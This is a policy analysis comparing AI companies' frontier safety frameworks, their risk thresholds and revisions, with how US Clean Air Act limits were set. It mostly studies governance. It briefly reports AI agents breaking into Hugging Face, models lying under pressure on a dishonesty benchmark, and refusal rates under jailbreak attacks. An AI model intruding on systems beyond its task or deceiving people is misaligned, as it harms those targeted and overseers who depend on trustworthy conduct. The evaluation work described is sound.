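In 2025 Meta wrote that the science of evaluation was not robust enough to provide definitive numerical measures of uplift. A year later it gave several numbers, mostly as examples.

Meta's cybersecurity assessment begins with simple hacking puzzles. If, in every category, the model has less than a 75% chance of solving them within ten attempts, Meta rates it Moderate or lower. Otherwise Meta provisionally rates it High and completes harder tests before any deployment, including one of whether the model can break into a realistic corporate network without setting off standard alarms. The first threshold is cautious because a model that succeeds on only 13% of attempts would reach 75% over ten, if attempts are independent.

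Meta's example for biology is much less cautious. It uses BioTIER, a test of whether models refuse requests that could support the development of biological weapons. A model must refuse or respond safely at least 80% of the time, and at least 40% of the time under each attack in a typical set. A model could therefore pass while giving unsafe answers to up to 60% of requests from someone using a known jailbreak. Meta says it may raise these figures for more dangerous models, and it separately requires strong evidence that safeguards withstand attack. It does not explain how a 40% rate would provide that evidence, or how much harm that rate would allow.

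### Scores, ceilings and other triggers

xAI went furthest in using test scores as limits. Its 1 in 20 limit on answers to restricted questions comes from the framework xAI (2025) published in December of that year. xAI also required a model to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a benchmark that checks whether models lie under pressure.

These limits were easy to check, an advantage over "acceptable". But they were the same for weak and powerful models, although a 1 in 20 answer rate is far more dangerous when a model can give expert answers. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the forum LessWrong about an earlier version with the same limits, called them "near-meaningless" as evidence of safety. It also pointed out that xAI had dismissed concerns about one model's MASK results because the model was meant for coding, although the limit made no exception for coding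 models.

xAI (2026) dropped both numbers in June. It now estimates the probability and severity of harm, compares the result with risk tiers, adds a safety margin and makes an overall judgement. On paper this is close to a harm anchor. But xAI publishes neither the tiers nor the margin, so readers have lost two weak limits that they could check and gained a better method that they cannot.

Magic's trigger, as METR quoted it in December 2025, was a score above 50% on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. Once a model passed it, Magic had to add a full set of danger tests and planned safeguards to its policy before developing the model much further, and to halt development if the tests were not ready. Such a trigger is easy to apply, but it only determines when a company must start testing for danger, not whether a model is dangerous.

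In the text METR compared, Microsoft capped the remaining risk from a model at medium and promised to apply "state-of-the-art" safeguards to stay within that limit. For weapons, medium meant giving some help to an expert with a known threat. This cap resembles the limit that OpenAI abandoned in April 2025. It combines the two anchors because Microsoft would use the best available safeguards and pause if they were not sufficient. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) is a February update that the company expects to revise significantly.

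| Developer and version | Trigger | Required safeguard | Acceptance test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Abilities that open a path to severe harm, or to significant harm at tracked levels | Deployment safeguards; security at 2+ for critical misuse levels, SL3 or SL4 for AI research | Residual risk "acceptable", partly by comparison with rivals; a safety case at critical levels |
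| Meta, April 2026 | Substantial contribution to a threat scenario | Safeguards before release at High, and before further development at Critical | Evidence that safeguards reduce risk to moderate or lower |
| xAI, June 2026 | Unpublished risk tiers | Refusal training, filters and, where needed, restricted access | Overall judgement, with a safety margin |
| Microsoft, 2025 text | High or critical rating | State-of-the-art safeguards | Risk no higher than medium |
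| Amazon, 2025 text | A capability that could cause severe public harm | Measures against misuse and theft | Tests show that safeguards mitigate the risk adequately |
| Magic, 2025 text | Over 50% on LiveCodeBench | Danger tests and planned safeguards | Tests ready before substantial further development |

### How many developers say they would stop?

METR found conditions for halting development in eight of the twelve frameworks it compared in December 2025: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA and the Emirati company G42. Nine had conditions for halting deployment, including those of Amazon, xAI and the Korean company Naver, which had none for halting development. Only Cohere's had neither.

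The eight commitments METR counted vary widely in strength. G42 would pause development if it could not achieve the security level a model required. NVIDIA referred only to "mechanisms to pause development when necessary", which doesn't specify when a pause would be necessary. METR included Google because the company's conditions for accepting a risk imply a halt, though they don't explicitly commit it to one.

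The count also predates several revisions. Anthropic's firmest promises to delay now depend on its competitors, and Meta has replaced "Stop development". xAI moved in the other direction. Since June 2026, it has promised to proceed with development only if it judges the risks acceptable, in words taken almost exactly from the European Union's Code of Practice.

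## Do the revisions follow feasibility, competition or new evidence about harm?

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have all rewritten their frameworks at least once. A developer might lower its requirements because the safeguards are too hard to build, because its rivals do less, or because it has learned more about the danger. No single explanation covers all the changes. Difficulty best explains which safeguards developers gave up. Competition explains a group of clauses that hardly existed in 2023. Learning more about the danger explains some of the changes to capability thresholds, although developers seldom cited a new finding.

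### The four tests across developers

In the broadest comparison, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, six researchers at the non-profit SaferAI scored twelve developers' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 0%, for a framework that never mentioned the point, to 100%, for exemplary treatment. Anthropic came first with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%. The scores involve judgement, and they measure what companies have promised in writing, not what they do or whether their thresholds are set at the right level. SaferAI also helped to write G42's framework, which came third.

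No developer passes the first test, which is to state a tolerable level of harm. SaferAI found no framework that combined a severity with a probability or described how the company had decided what risk to accept. xAI specified a severity (more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage) but no probability.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, reached a similar result when it compared five of the frameworks with the European Union's Code of Practice, which asks developers to set measurable thresholds for acceptable risk and justify them. According to the Institute, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had explained how it defined its thresholds. This is slightly harsh on OpenAI, whose framework describes the danger behind each threshold, but doesn't explain why the threshold is at that level and not a lower one. The Institute also found that Google DeepMind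 referred to "ongoing analysis" without giving details, and that Anthropic was "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold" for weapons and shared its list of worrying capabilities only with selected organisations. xAI had numbers, but didn't link them to a threat scenario or a particular safeguard. The Institute found no public framework from DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud.

Both groups judged the 2025 policies. Of the five developers the Institute compared, only OpenAI still uses the same framework, and the newer versions do no better on this test. For example, xAI now has risk tiers but does not publish them.

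The second test is what developers do if their safeguards fall short. Most promise to hold back in some circumstances, which on paper suggests that their thresholds follow tolerable harm more than achievable safeguards. But SaferAI gave no developer more than 50% for its commitment to halt development. Anthropic was one of the four that scored 50%, and it has since replaced the policy that was scored with promises that depend more on what its rivals do.

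The fourth test is whether a limit tightens when better safeguards appear, and no developer clearly passes that either. The closest are Anthropic's promise to try to match a rival's better safeguard and Microsoft's promise of "state-of-the-art" protection. SaferAI calculated that a developer copying the best existing commitment on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. If developers promised whatever was achievable, they would presumably have copied more from one another. However, some of the best commitments may be easy to make only because the company is unlikely to have to keep them. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score came from outside the five leading developers.

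### Sixteen revisions

The third test concerns the reasons developers give for changing a limit. An asterisk in the table marks a change that fits more than one explanation.

| Date and developer | What changed | Direction | Stated reason | Anchor suggested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2024, Anthropic | Trigger for self-copying models became a checkpoint | Looser | These abilities do not need ASL-3 | Harm* |
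| Oct 2024, Anthropic | New threshold for AI research | Stricter | Progress could outpace the handling of risks | Harm |
| Oct 2024, Anthropic | Wider exception for rivals with weak safeguards | Looser | Anthropic would add little risk | Competitor |
| Feb 2025, Google DeepMind | No more requirement to block all access to the most dangerous abilities | Looser | One review process can cover every level | Feasibility* |
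| Apr 2025, OpenAI | No fixed ceiling on residual risk | Looser | The lower risk levels played no operational part | Unclear* |
| Apr 2025, OpenAI | New clause on rivals' unsafe releases | Looser | Such a release could change the risk landscape | Competitor |
| Apr 2025, OpenAI | No more thresholds for persuasion | Looser | Persuasion does not meet the criteria for severe harm | Harm* |
| May 2025, Anthropic | ASL-3 security no longer covers sophisticated insiders | Looser | The threats do not warrant it | Harm* |
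| Aug 2025, xAI | No more promise of outside tests of safeguards | Looser | None identified | Unclear |
| Sept 2025, Google DeepMind | Rivals' models can count in release decisions | Looser | None identified | Competitor |
| Feb 2026, Anthropic | Higher safeguards became recommendations for the industry | Looser | Pausing alone could backfire, and one company may be unable to comply | Competitor, feasibility* |
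| Apr 2026, Google DeepMind | Stronger security against misuse, and new levels for lesser harm | Stricter | None identified | Harm* |
| Apr 2026, Meta | "Substantial" contribution to a catastrophe is enough for a Critical rating | Stricter | None identified | Harm* |
| May 2026, Anthropic | Threshold for novel weapons now depends on replacing scarce experts | Mixed | Better match to the threat | Harm |
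| June 2026, xAI | Unpublished risk tiers replaced two test-score limits | Mixed | None identified | Harm* |
| July 2026, Anthropic | AI progress must also double its fastest earlier pace | Looser | A steady pace would not signal runaway progress | Harm* |

Eleven of the sixteen changes made a framework looser, three made it stricter and two did both. The count depends on the selection, which leaves out procedural changes, several of which made a framework stricter. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to approve the outside reviewers of its Risk Reports. Anthropic accounts for seven of the rows, partly because it publishes a changelog. SaferAI credits Anthropic with explaining its 2026 rewrite at length, but found no clear justification for the changes that xAI and Google DeepMind made in 2025.

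Anthropic's February 2026 revision is the only one of these that openly cites the difficulty of complying. Companies have an obvious reason to prefer other explanations, so what they dropped and when may be better evidence of their motives than what they said.

### Demands that were hard to meet

If feasibility drives the revisions, developers should relax requirements for safeguards that are hard to build and keep requirements for safeguards they already have. Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite fits this prediction closely. GovAI observed that Anthropic lowered none of its existing protections and weakened only its commitment to build stronger ones. Google DeepMind's deletions also fit, since it removed a standard and a threshold that nobody knew how to meet.

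The frameworks are also most detailed where the safeguards are most familiar. In the versions that SaferAI assessed, OpenAI described its security controls for High models but not for Critical ones, and G42 defined safeguards against misuse for its first three levels but not the fourth. Safeguards against loss of control were the weakest, with a median score of 6%. This pattern is only limited evidence that thresholds follow achievable safeguards, because even a developer that bases its thresholds on tolerable harm can't specify a safeguard that doesn't exist yet. The stronger evidence is that Anthropic stopped promising the higher safeguards once its models were approaching the higher levels.

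The limits that developers tightened are harder to explain this way. Google DeepMind may have recommended stronger security because it had become cheaper, but Meta lowered its bar for a Critical rating, which makes its obligations harder to avoid.

Costly delays also suggest that feasibility isn't the whole explanation. OpenAI paused its largest reinforcement learning run while it secured Astra, and kept the model's most dangerous cyber abilities from most customers. Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in November 2026, as Eadicicco reported, although it had by then dropped its promise to pause until its safeguards were adequate. A developer guided only by feasibility would have released these models with the best protection it had. Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its commercial lead for its mission, but outsiders can't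 easily check that broader claim.

### Clauses about rivals

If competition drives the revisions, we would expect new clauses that refer to rivals, and these have become more common. Anthropic's 2023 exception covered only an extreme emergency, but GovAI reports that the company widened it in the second version of its policy. Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. OpenAI added its own clause in April 2025, and Google DeepMind began to allow comparisons with rivals' models that September.

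SaferAI found that several developers, including these three and Meta, measure risk relative to competitors, and warned that this could weaken standards across the industry. For example, two companies might take turns releasing models, each accepting a risk up to 10% higher than that of its rival's latest model. After ten releases, the risk could be about 2.6 times (1.1¹⁰) its starting level, without either company having broken its own rule. But a company that keeps a fixed threshold may lose ground to competitors with weaker safeguards, as the Frontier Model Forum has pointed out.

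So far these clauses have changed the policies more than they have changed any publicly known release. OpenAI did not use its clause for Astra. Meta has moved away from this approach, and a rival's dangerous AI is no longer grounds for excluding a catastrophe from Meta's framework.

GovAI worried that other companies would treat Anthropic's 2026 rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. The next revisions don't clearly show this happening. Two months later, Google DeepMind strengthened its recommended security, and Meta made its Critical rating easier to reach, though it also replaced "Stop development" with "Develop with Mitigations". Both companies may have drafted most of their changes before they saw Anthropic's, so the effect could still appear in later revisions.

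### What developers learned

If developers are learning about harm, their changes should follow evaluations or better threat models and should sometimes tighten a limit. The threshold for AI research that Anthropic added in 2024 fits this pattern, as does its later attempt to define more exactly what stops people from making novel weapons.

New evidence about harm could explain the revisions even though most of them loosened the limits. Google DeepMind said it had set its early levels conservatively, and OpenAI called most of its levels speculative, so better information could reasonably have loosened more limits than it tightened. Some of the loosening was justified by a low risk of harm. In October 2024, Anthropic stopped requiring its ASL-2 security to prevent distillation, in which someone trains another model on a model's outputs. It reasoned that models at that level were not yet dangerous,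 and copying a harmless model does not create a catastrophic risk.

Developers rarely cite new evidence about harm when they make these revisions. Anthropic cited none about insiders when it excluded them, and OpenAI cited none about persuasion when it dropped that category. GovAI noted that Anthropic also removed radiological and nuclear weapons from its policy in February 2026 without explanation, and could only guess that the company now thought them unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The clearest finding Anthropic reported that month was that its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold, which is evidence about the tests rather than about how dangerous the models are.

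Companies' learning from new evidence about harm is easier to see in their actions than in their frameworks. OpenAI tightened its security after its agents broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models after a series of cybersecurity incidents.

### Were the safeguards ready first?

When a developer gives little explanation for a revision, the timing can help suggest a reason. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. According to SaferAI, xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's cybersecurity thresholds, and the final framework, published that August, no longer included them. The timing makes it look as if xAI removed the thresholds because Grok 4 exceeded them, but it doesn't prove it.

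The first use of stronger safeguards for biology is harder to interpret. Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025. Seven months earlier, it had published a plan for four layers of protection: access controls, real-time classifiers that screen requests and answers, slower and more thorough monitoring, and rapid response to new jailbreaks. Its staff were already building these layers, and many of the security measures were in place.

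OpenAI first treated a model as High in biology in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI called this a precaution in the system card, because it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It had been using an automated monitor for biological risks on two earlier models, o3 and o4-mini, since April. Both companies therefore had much of the protection ready, or nearly ready, before they treated a model as dangerous enough to require it.

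Outsiders can't tell from an announcement whether a company switched on its safeguards as a precaution or because they were finally ready. A company that acts as soon as it can no longer rule out the danger can make the same announcement, on the same day, as one that had doubts for months but waited for its safeguards to be ready. To tell the difference, outsiders would need to know when the doubts began and whether the company held back a model because of them, and companies rarely publish either fact.

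It is also possible that the threshold led Anthropic to get the safeguards ready. Anthropic says that it developed more accurate classifiers to comply with ASL-3, and that it could implement the standard at reasonable cost. If so, a requirement based on harm pushed the company to expand what was feasible. But the standard turned out to be affordable, so this case doesn't show what Anthropic would have done with an unaffordable one.

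Astra is a more informative case because the warning came before the safeguards, and OpenAI released the model only after putting them in place.

### The cost of declaring a threshold crossed

Strict thresholds can also discourage companies from admitting they have crossed them. GovAI reports this as one of the justifications for Anthropic's 2026 rewrite. Under the old policy, crossing a higher threshold would have required very costly safeguards or even a pause. Anthropic therefore had an incentive not to declare a threshold crossed, which could have misled the public about the risk.

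The incentive is strongest when the evidence is ambiguous. Suppose a company thinks there is a 50% chance that its model has crossed a threshold, and that declaring this would mean a six-month pause. The company is certain to lose six months if it declares, but it may lose nothing if it decides that the evidence is inconclusive. For most of these thresholds the evidence really is inconclusive, so the company can avoid declaring without lying, by asking for a little more proof each time.

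*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2", which was the threshold. In the private version, which METR read, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. Anthropic also thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, so its public wording was defensible, but "roughly two" was also defensible and less convenient for Anthropic.

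Three months later, Anthropic declared the threshold met, under a policy that no longer automatically required a pause. This fits the incentive argument, since the declaration would now disrupt the company much less. But Anthropic may also have had a legal reason. It made the declaration in a prospectus, where leaving out an important risk can expose a company to lawsuits, and Zinner found no separate announcement on its website. In the same filing, Anthropic acknowledges that it had previously failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. A late declaration may therefore be due to evidence that was slow to emerge rather than reluctance.

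OpenAI's decision on Astra goes against the incentive, since it rated the model Critical when doing so was expensive.

Removing the penalty makes it easier for a developer to be honest, but it also means the threshold constrains the developer much less. GovAI still preferred this to the alternatives. If Anthropic had paused alone, it would have fallen behind. If it had kept the promise and then invoked its exception for rivals, it would have had a reason to argue that the risk it added was small even when it wasn't.

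A less drastic solution is to add lower thresholds with milder consequences, so that a company loses little by admitting that a model has reached one. Anthropic writes that this may be sensible for automated AI research, and Google DeepMind already does something similar with its tracked levels. The highest threshold would still require demanding safeguards, so the company would still have an incentive not to admit reaching it, but by then it would have publicly acknowledged that its models were getting close.

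## How were limits on emissions anchored?

The US Clean Air Act has based emission limits on both tolerable harm and achievable safeguards. When Congress rewrote the law in 1970, it told the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to limit common air pollutants according to their effects on health. It also ordered carmakers to cut exhaust emissions by 90%, although the technology to do so did not yet exist. For toxic pollutants, it told EPA to protect the public with "an ample margin of safety". EPA struggled to apply that standard for twenty years, and in 1990 Congress told the agency to start instead from what the cleanest existing plants achieved.

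### Air quality standards

The national air quality standards cap the concentration of pollutants such as ozone and fine particles in outdoor air. In *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations, Inc.* (2001), the U.S. Supreme Court said EPA must identify the highest concentration that public health can tolerate, lower it to leave a margin of safety, and set the standard there. The agency may not consider what compliance will cost.

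The companies and states that challenged this rule argued that a very strict standard could close whole industries and impoverish their workers, which would also damage health. Justice Scalia, who wrote the opinion, called this "unquestionably true" but found that Congress had dealt with it elsewhere in the act. For instance, the 1970 law let EPA waive a deadline for a plant that was essential to public health or welfare if the necessary controls did not exist. Congress had told EPA to consider costs in many other sections, so the Court would not read that permission into a section that lacked it.

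Feasibility starts to matter once EPA has set the standard. Each state decides in its plan which sources must cut their emissions and by how much. The Court described the state agency as the most important place to argue that a cut is too expensive or technically impossible. Areas that exceed the standard face extra restrictions and deadlines. In the symbols used earlier, R\* stays fixed, but how states reach it and how long they have depend on M, the set of available safeguards.

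EPA's procedure is less exact than it sounds. Ozone and particles do some harm at any concentration above zero, so even a level that health can "tolerate" hurts some people. A lower court ruled against EPA partly because the agency had not explained "how much is too much". The Supreme Court reversed that ruling and held that Congress need not supply a criterion for deciding this. A legally binding limit based on tolerable harm can therefore rest on judgement without a stated probability, as AI developers' thresholds do. But EPA has to base its judgement on published evidence, review it every five years and defend it in court.

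In 2024, for example, EPA lowered the annual limit on fine particles, known as PM2.5, from 12.0 to 9.0 micrograms per cubic metre of air. *PM2.5 violations after D.C. Circuit ruling* (Jones, 2026) reports that EPA's scientific advisers all agreed that 12.0 was inadequate. Most preferred a new limit between 8 and 10, while a minority preferred 10 to 11.

The World Health Organization tightened its guideline to 5 micrograms in 2021. If harm rose in proportion to concentration, people in a city at the American limit would suffer 1.8 times as much harm from particles as people in a city at the guideline. The guideline is advice, while the American limit creates legal duties. But EPA may not use cost to justify the gap, only its reading of the health evidence and of the word "requisite", which the Supreme Court took to mean sufficient but not more than necessary. An official who knows that a limit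 would be ruinously expensive may still find the evidence for it less convincing, and a court would struggle to detect that.

Under President Trump, EPA asked the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, to strike down the agency's own 2024 limit. Daly (2026) reported in *Appeals court rejects Trump EPA bid to abandon rule restricting deadly soot* that EPA argued its previous leaders had acted unreasonably by failing to consider costs to business. The court unanimously refused on June 26, 2026.

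EPA had also delayed implementing the limit. In July a federal court in California ordered it to identify the areas that violate the limit by February 6, 2027, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Court Orders EPA to Implement National Soot Standard* (2026). The limit is in force, but the extra restrictions on polluted areas depend on that list. The government could delay a harm-anchored limit but could not remove it because of its cost.

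Some economists think that considering health alone is a poor way to set limits. *clean air is the sky the limit*, an article in the magazine Resources, asked how disproportionate a burden society was willing to bear for treating clean air as priceless. The objection is strongest for pollutants with no safe level, because health alone gives no reason to set a limit above zero. Any higher limit has to rest on something else, and the law prevents EPA from openly citing cost, the most obvious candidate.

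### Cars: a limit ahead of the technology

Before 1970, federal limits on car exhaust were anchored to feasibility, meaning they were meant to match what existing technology could achieve. Progress was slow, and a cabinet secretary testified in 1967 that the technology tended to "meander along until some sort of regulation took it by the hand". Two years later, the Justice Department sued the four largest carmakers, alleging that they had conspired to delay the development of emission controls. This history, which the D.C. Circuit recounts in *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), shows a weakness of the feasibility anchor. If regulators require only what available equipment can do, an industry may benefit from not developing better equipment.

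Congress therefore reversed the order. It required 1975 cars to emit at least 90% less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons (unburned fuel) than the 1970 limits allowed. EPA translated this into limits of 3.4 grams of carbon monoxide and 0.41 grams of hydrocarbons per mile. Congress knew that carmakers might fail, so it added what one senator called a "realistic escape hatch". EPA could suspend the limits for one year if that was essential to the public interest, the company had tried in good faith, effective technology was unavailable, and a National Academy of Sciences study did not indicate that such technology was available.

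Five manufacturers applied for the suspension in 1972. EPA had results from 500 test cars, but only one had met both limits, and none had covered the 50,000 miles over which a car had to comply. The Academy had concluded that the necessary technology was "not available at this time", though it thought the larger manufacturers might succeed under certain conditions. EPA still refused the applications because it predicted that the companies could comply by 1975.

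EPA predicted a car's emissions at 50,000 miles by multiplying its emissions at 4,000 miles by a "deterioration factor." For Ford's cars, EPA used an average factor of 0.80, which implies that emissions fall as a car ages. EPA never explained why they would. The Academy had used a factor of 2.5. If a car emitted 0.30 grams of hydrocarbons per mile at 4,000 miles, EPA's factor would give 0.24 grams at 50,000 miles, well within the limit, while the Academy's would give 0.75 grams, nearly double the limit.

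The court sent the decision back to EPA. It accepted that the agency could rely on technology still in development, but required it to show that its prediction method was reliable. The court set the standard of proof by comparing two mistakes. The Academy expected a wrongly granted delay to have little effect on total emissions, because 1974 cars already emitted 80% less hydrocarbons and 69% less carbon monoxide than uncontrolled ones. If EPA wrongly refused one, it would have to shut down much of the car industry or, more realistically, relax the limits at the last minute.

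An EPA official had argued that wrongly refusing a delay was safer than wrongly granting one, because the agency could still relax the standard at the last minute but could not take back a delay. The judges disagreed because a late relaxation would hurt Ford, which seemed to have a technological lead. Ford would already have retooled to build cleaner cars that performed worse when the government lowered the requirement to suit its slowest competitor. The judges also worried that drivers would keep their old, dirtier cars if the new ones were expensive and unpleasant to drive. But they did not support any delay beyond one year, and reasoned that allowing a limited exception makes it easier to hold firmly to a strict rule.

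On April 11, 1973, EPA issued a new decision, this time granting the delay and setting weaker interim limits (*Decision of the Administrator*). More delays followed. In 1975 President Gerald Ford asked Congress to modify the rules again, proposing emission controls that would still allow a 40% improvement in fuel efficiency within four years (*Statement by the President*, 1975). Congress settled the timetable in 1977.

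| Model year | Hydrocarbons, grams per mile | Carbon monoxide, grams per mile |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 level implied by the 90% cut | 4.1 | 34 |
| 1975, as first required | 0.41 | 3.4 |
| 1975, after the delay (outside California) | 1.5 | 15 |
| 1980 | 0.41 | 7.0 |
| 1981 | 0.41 | 3.4 |

The original limits took effect five years late for hydrocarbons and six years late for carbon monoxide, with temporary waivers for some cars. By then the catalytic converter, which was experimental in the 1972 tests, was standard equipment. The deadline had been unrealistic, but Congress had kept the limits. The episode is good evidence that a limit set ahead of the technology can speed up invention. But carmakers had unusually favourable conditions, because engineers could measure their progress cheaply on a test stand and everyone agreed on the test.

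### Toxic pollutants before 1990

Toxic pollutants can cause cancer, birth defects and other serious illnesses, usually near the plants that emit them. The 1970 law required EPA to list each pollutant and set an emission limit that provided an "ample margin of safety to protect the public health". For many of these chemicals, scientists could not identify a dose that was certain to be harmless. Read literally, the law seemed to require zero emissions of these chemicals, and therefore the closure of every plant that used them.

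The D.C. Circuit's *Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc. v. U.S. Environmental Protection Agency* (1987) describes how EPA regulated vinyl chloride, a carcinogenic gas used to make plastics. EPA decided that it could require the lowest emissions achievable with the best available technology, provided that the cost of closing the industry would be "grossly disproportionate" to the remaining risk. This resembled ALARP, but without an upper limit on risk.

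The 1976 rule cut emissions by 95%. EPA had estimated that uncontrolled plants would cause up to 20 cancers a year among the 4.6 million people living around them, so at most about one a year would remain. That risk might well have been tolerable, but EPA never said whether it was. An environmental group sued, and EPA settled by proposing to lower one of the limits from 10 to 5 parts per million, with zero as the eventual goal. EPA took no final action for more than seven years, then withdrew the proposal in 1985 because parts of it were too expensive and no technology had reliably achieved lower emissions.

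Another group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, challenged the withdrawal and argued that the limit had to be zero. At the hearing, a judge asked about a chemical known to cause harm at 100 parts per million. EPA's lawyer replied that the agency could set the limit at 99 if that was the lowest feasible level and going lower would cost grossly too much. Anchoring a limit to feasibility is least attractive in a case like this, because people breathing 99 parts per million would almost certainly be harmed too.

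The court rejected both positions. It held that EPA must first decide what level of emissions is "safe", considering only health. A safe level could carry some risk, since people drive cars and breathe city air without considering either unsafe. EPA had to find the level of risk that is acceptable "in the world in which we live", and if no level was acceptable, the limit had to be zero. EPA could then consider cost and technology in deciding how far below the safe level to set the limit, and could require the lowest feasible emissions. The ruling in effect added the upper limit that EPA's version of ALARP lacked.

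### One in 10,000 and one in a million

The court left EPA to decide what was acceptable. The agency's answer came in a rule on benzene, a carcinogen that escapes from chemical plants and storage tanks. EPA's *National Emission Standards for Hazardous Air Pollutants* (1989) describes four options that the agency had considered:

- judge each case on all the health evidence
- accept no more than one cancer case a year in total
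- accept a lifetime cancer risk of up to about 1 in 10,000 for the most exposed person
- accept a lifetime cancer risk of up to about 1 in a million for that person

The options can give opposite results. Suppose 100 people live beside a plant that gives each of them a lifetime cancer risk of 1 in 1,000. The plant would cause about one case every 700 years, well within a limit of one case a year, but each person's risk would be ten times the limit of 1 in 10,000. If a chemical instead gave 100 million people a lifetime risk of 1 in 100,000 each, everyone would be within the individual limit, but about 14 people a year would get cancer, above the limit of one.

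EPA combined the options in two steps. It would first presume that a lifetime risk of up to about 1 in 10,000 for the most exposed person was acceptable, and check this against other health evidence, including the number of people affected. It would then try to reduce the risk to 1 in a million for as many people as possible, taking account of cost and feasibility. The 1 in 10,000 figure is for someone who breathes the highest concentration all day for 70 years. Spread evenly over that time, it comes to about 1 in 700,000 a year, far below the British nuclear limit of 1 in 10,000 a year.

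EPA chose 1 in 10,000 as a figure that was lower than many common risks and consistent with its earlier decisions, rather than deriving it from a theory of acceptable risk. It had surveyed risks that people already live with, which ranged from 1 in 10 to 1 in 10 million over a lifetime, and concluded that no single factor makes a risk acceptable. It also warned that estimates of cancer risk were less precise than they looked, so it treated the figure as a presumption rather than a rigid line.

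The two steps led to different decisions for different plants. EPA required more controls at benzene storage tanks, where it estimated that the highest individual risk was between 4 in 100,000 and 4 in 10,000. It expected the controls to lower that risk to about 3 in 100,000. At plants making ethylbenzene and styrene, the highest risk was 2 in 100,000, and EPA expected about one cancer case nationwide every 300 years. Further controls would have cost $200,000 a year and reduced emissions by less than 1%, so EPA required none, even though the most exposed person's risk was 20 times its goal of 1 in a million. EPA estimated that more than 99% of people living within 50 kilometres of the sources it examined would be at or below that level. The Los Angeles Times (1989) reported that EPA expected the final rules to cut benzene emissions by 20,000 tons within two years.

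### Why Congress changed course

By 1990 EPA had listed eight toxic pollutants and completed standards for seven: beryllium, mercury, vinyl chloride, asbestos, benzene, radionuclides and arsenic. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Hazardous Air Pollutants Under the Clean Air Act* (2026) describes a Senate committee's concern about this slow pace.

The harm anchor partly explains why EPA was slow, because the agency had to assess each chemical's risk before it could act. But *Vinyl Chloride* (Marchant and Brownell, 1989) blamed a basic dispute about which factors EPA could consider and how much risk was acceptable. EPA was not using a harm anchor for much of the period, since it had based the vinyl chloride limit on technology. It settled on its two-step method only in September 1989, and Congress overhauled the program 14 months later. The delay is therefore better evidence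 against leaving the tolerable risk undefined than against defining it.

Congress now listed 189 pollutants itself and told EPA to regulate them by type of plant instead of one chemical at a time. For large sources, EPA first sets a technology-based standard. *The Public Health and Welfare*, a title of the U.S. Code, requires the greatest reduction EPA considers achievable, taking cost into account, but also sets a minimum that EPA cannot relax because of cost. A new plant must do at least as well as the best-controlled similar plant. Existing plants must at least match the average of the best-performing 12%, or of the best five if there are fewer than 30 plants of that type.

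Suppose 50 plants make the same product. The best 12% are six plants, which emit 2, 3, 3, 4, 5 and 7 grams of a toxic chemical per kilogram of product. Their average is 4 grams, so that is the floor for existing plants, and a new plant may emit no more than 2. Four plants already comply with the floor, and the other 46 have to cut their emissions. EPA can set a limit below 4 grams for existing plants if it thinks the extra reduction is worth the cost, but it can't allow more than 4.

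EPA can calculate this floor without knowing how dangerous the chemical is, so it can set the floor much faster than a health-based limit. The floor is also realistic, because some plants already meet it. But it depends entirely on how much the cleanest plants emit. If the best six plants emitted an average of 15 grams, the floor would be 15 grams, however many people that harmed. And in an industry with only five plants, roughly the number of leading AI developers, the "best five" would be all of them, so the floor would be the industry's average.

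### Checking the remaining risk

Congress dealt with this problem by adding a second stage. Within eight years of setting a technology standard, EPA must examine the remaining risk and tighten the standard if the public still lacks an ample margin of safety. If a carcinogen still gives the most exposed person a lifetime cancer risk of 1 in a million or more, EPA must issue a further standard. That standard does not necessarily have to reduce the risk to 1 in a million, because Congress kept the 1989 benzene method for this stage.

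In the invented example, all 50 plants might meet the 4-gram floor and still leave very different risks, depending on the chemical.

| Highest lifetime cancer risk at the 4-gram floor | What the second stage requires |
|---|---|
| 3 in 10 million | No further standard on grounds of cancer |
| 2 in 100,000 | A further standard, with cost and feasibility considered |
| 5 in 10,000 | Ordinarily a reduction to an acceptable level, whatever the cost |

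The law also lets EPA remove a type of plant from its list if no plant of that type gives anyone a lifetime cancer risk above 1 in a million. An industry that does little harm can therefore avoid the technology standards.

EPA must also review the technology standards at least every eight years, considering improvements in equipment and practices and revising the standards as necessary. No AI developer clearly has such a rule. The Congressional Research Service notes that EPA examines the remaining risk in the first review but not in later ones, so only the feasibility anchor is revisited regularly.

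### Results and criticisms

The technology stage was a clear success in the number of rules it produced. EPA has issued final standards for more than 230 types of source since 1990, including refineries, steel mills and chemical plants. In a July notice in the Federal Register (1999), EPA projected that the standards adopted by then would remove about one million tons of toxic pollutants a year by 2002. This forecast counted tons, although a ton of one chemical can be far more dangerous than a ton of another. Monitors have since recorded large falls in benzene in city air, but the industrial standards can't account for all of the decline because vehicles and petrol are also major sources of benzene.

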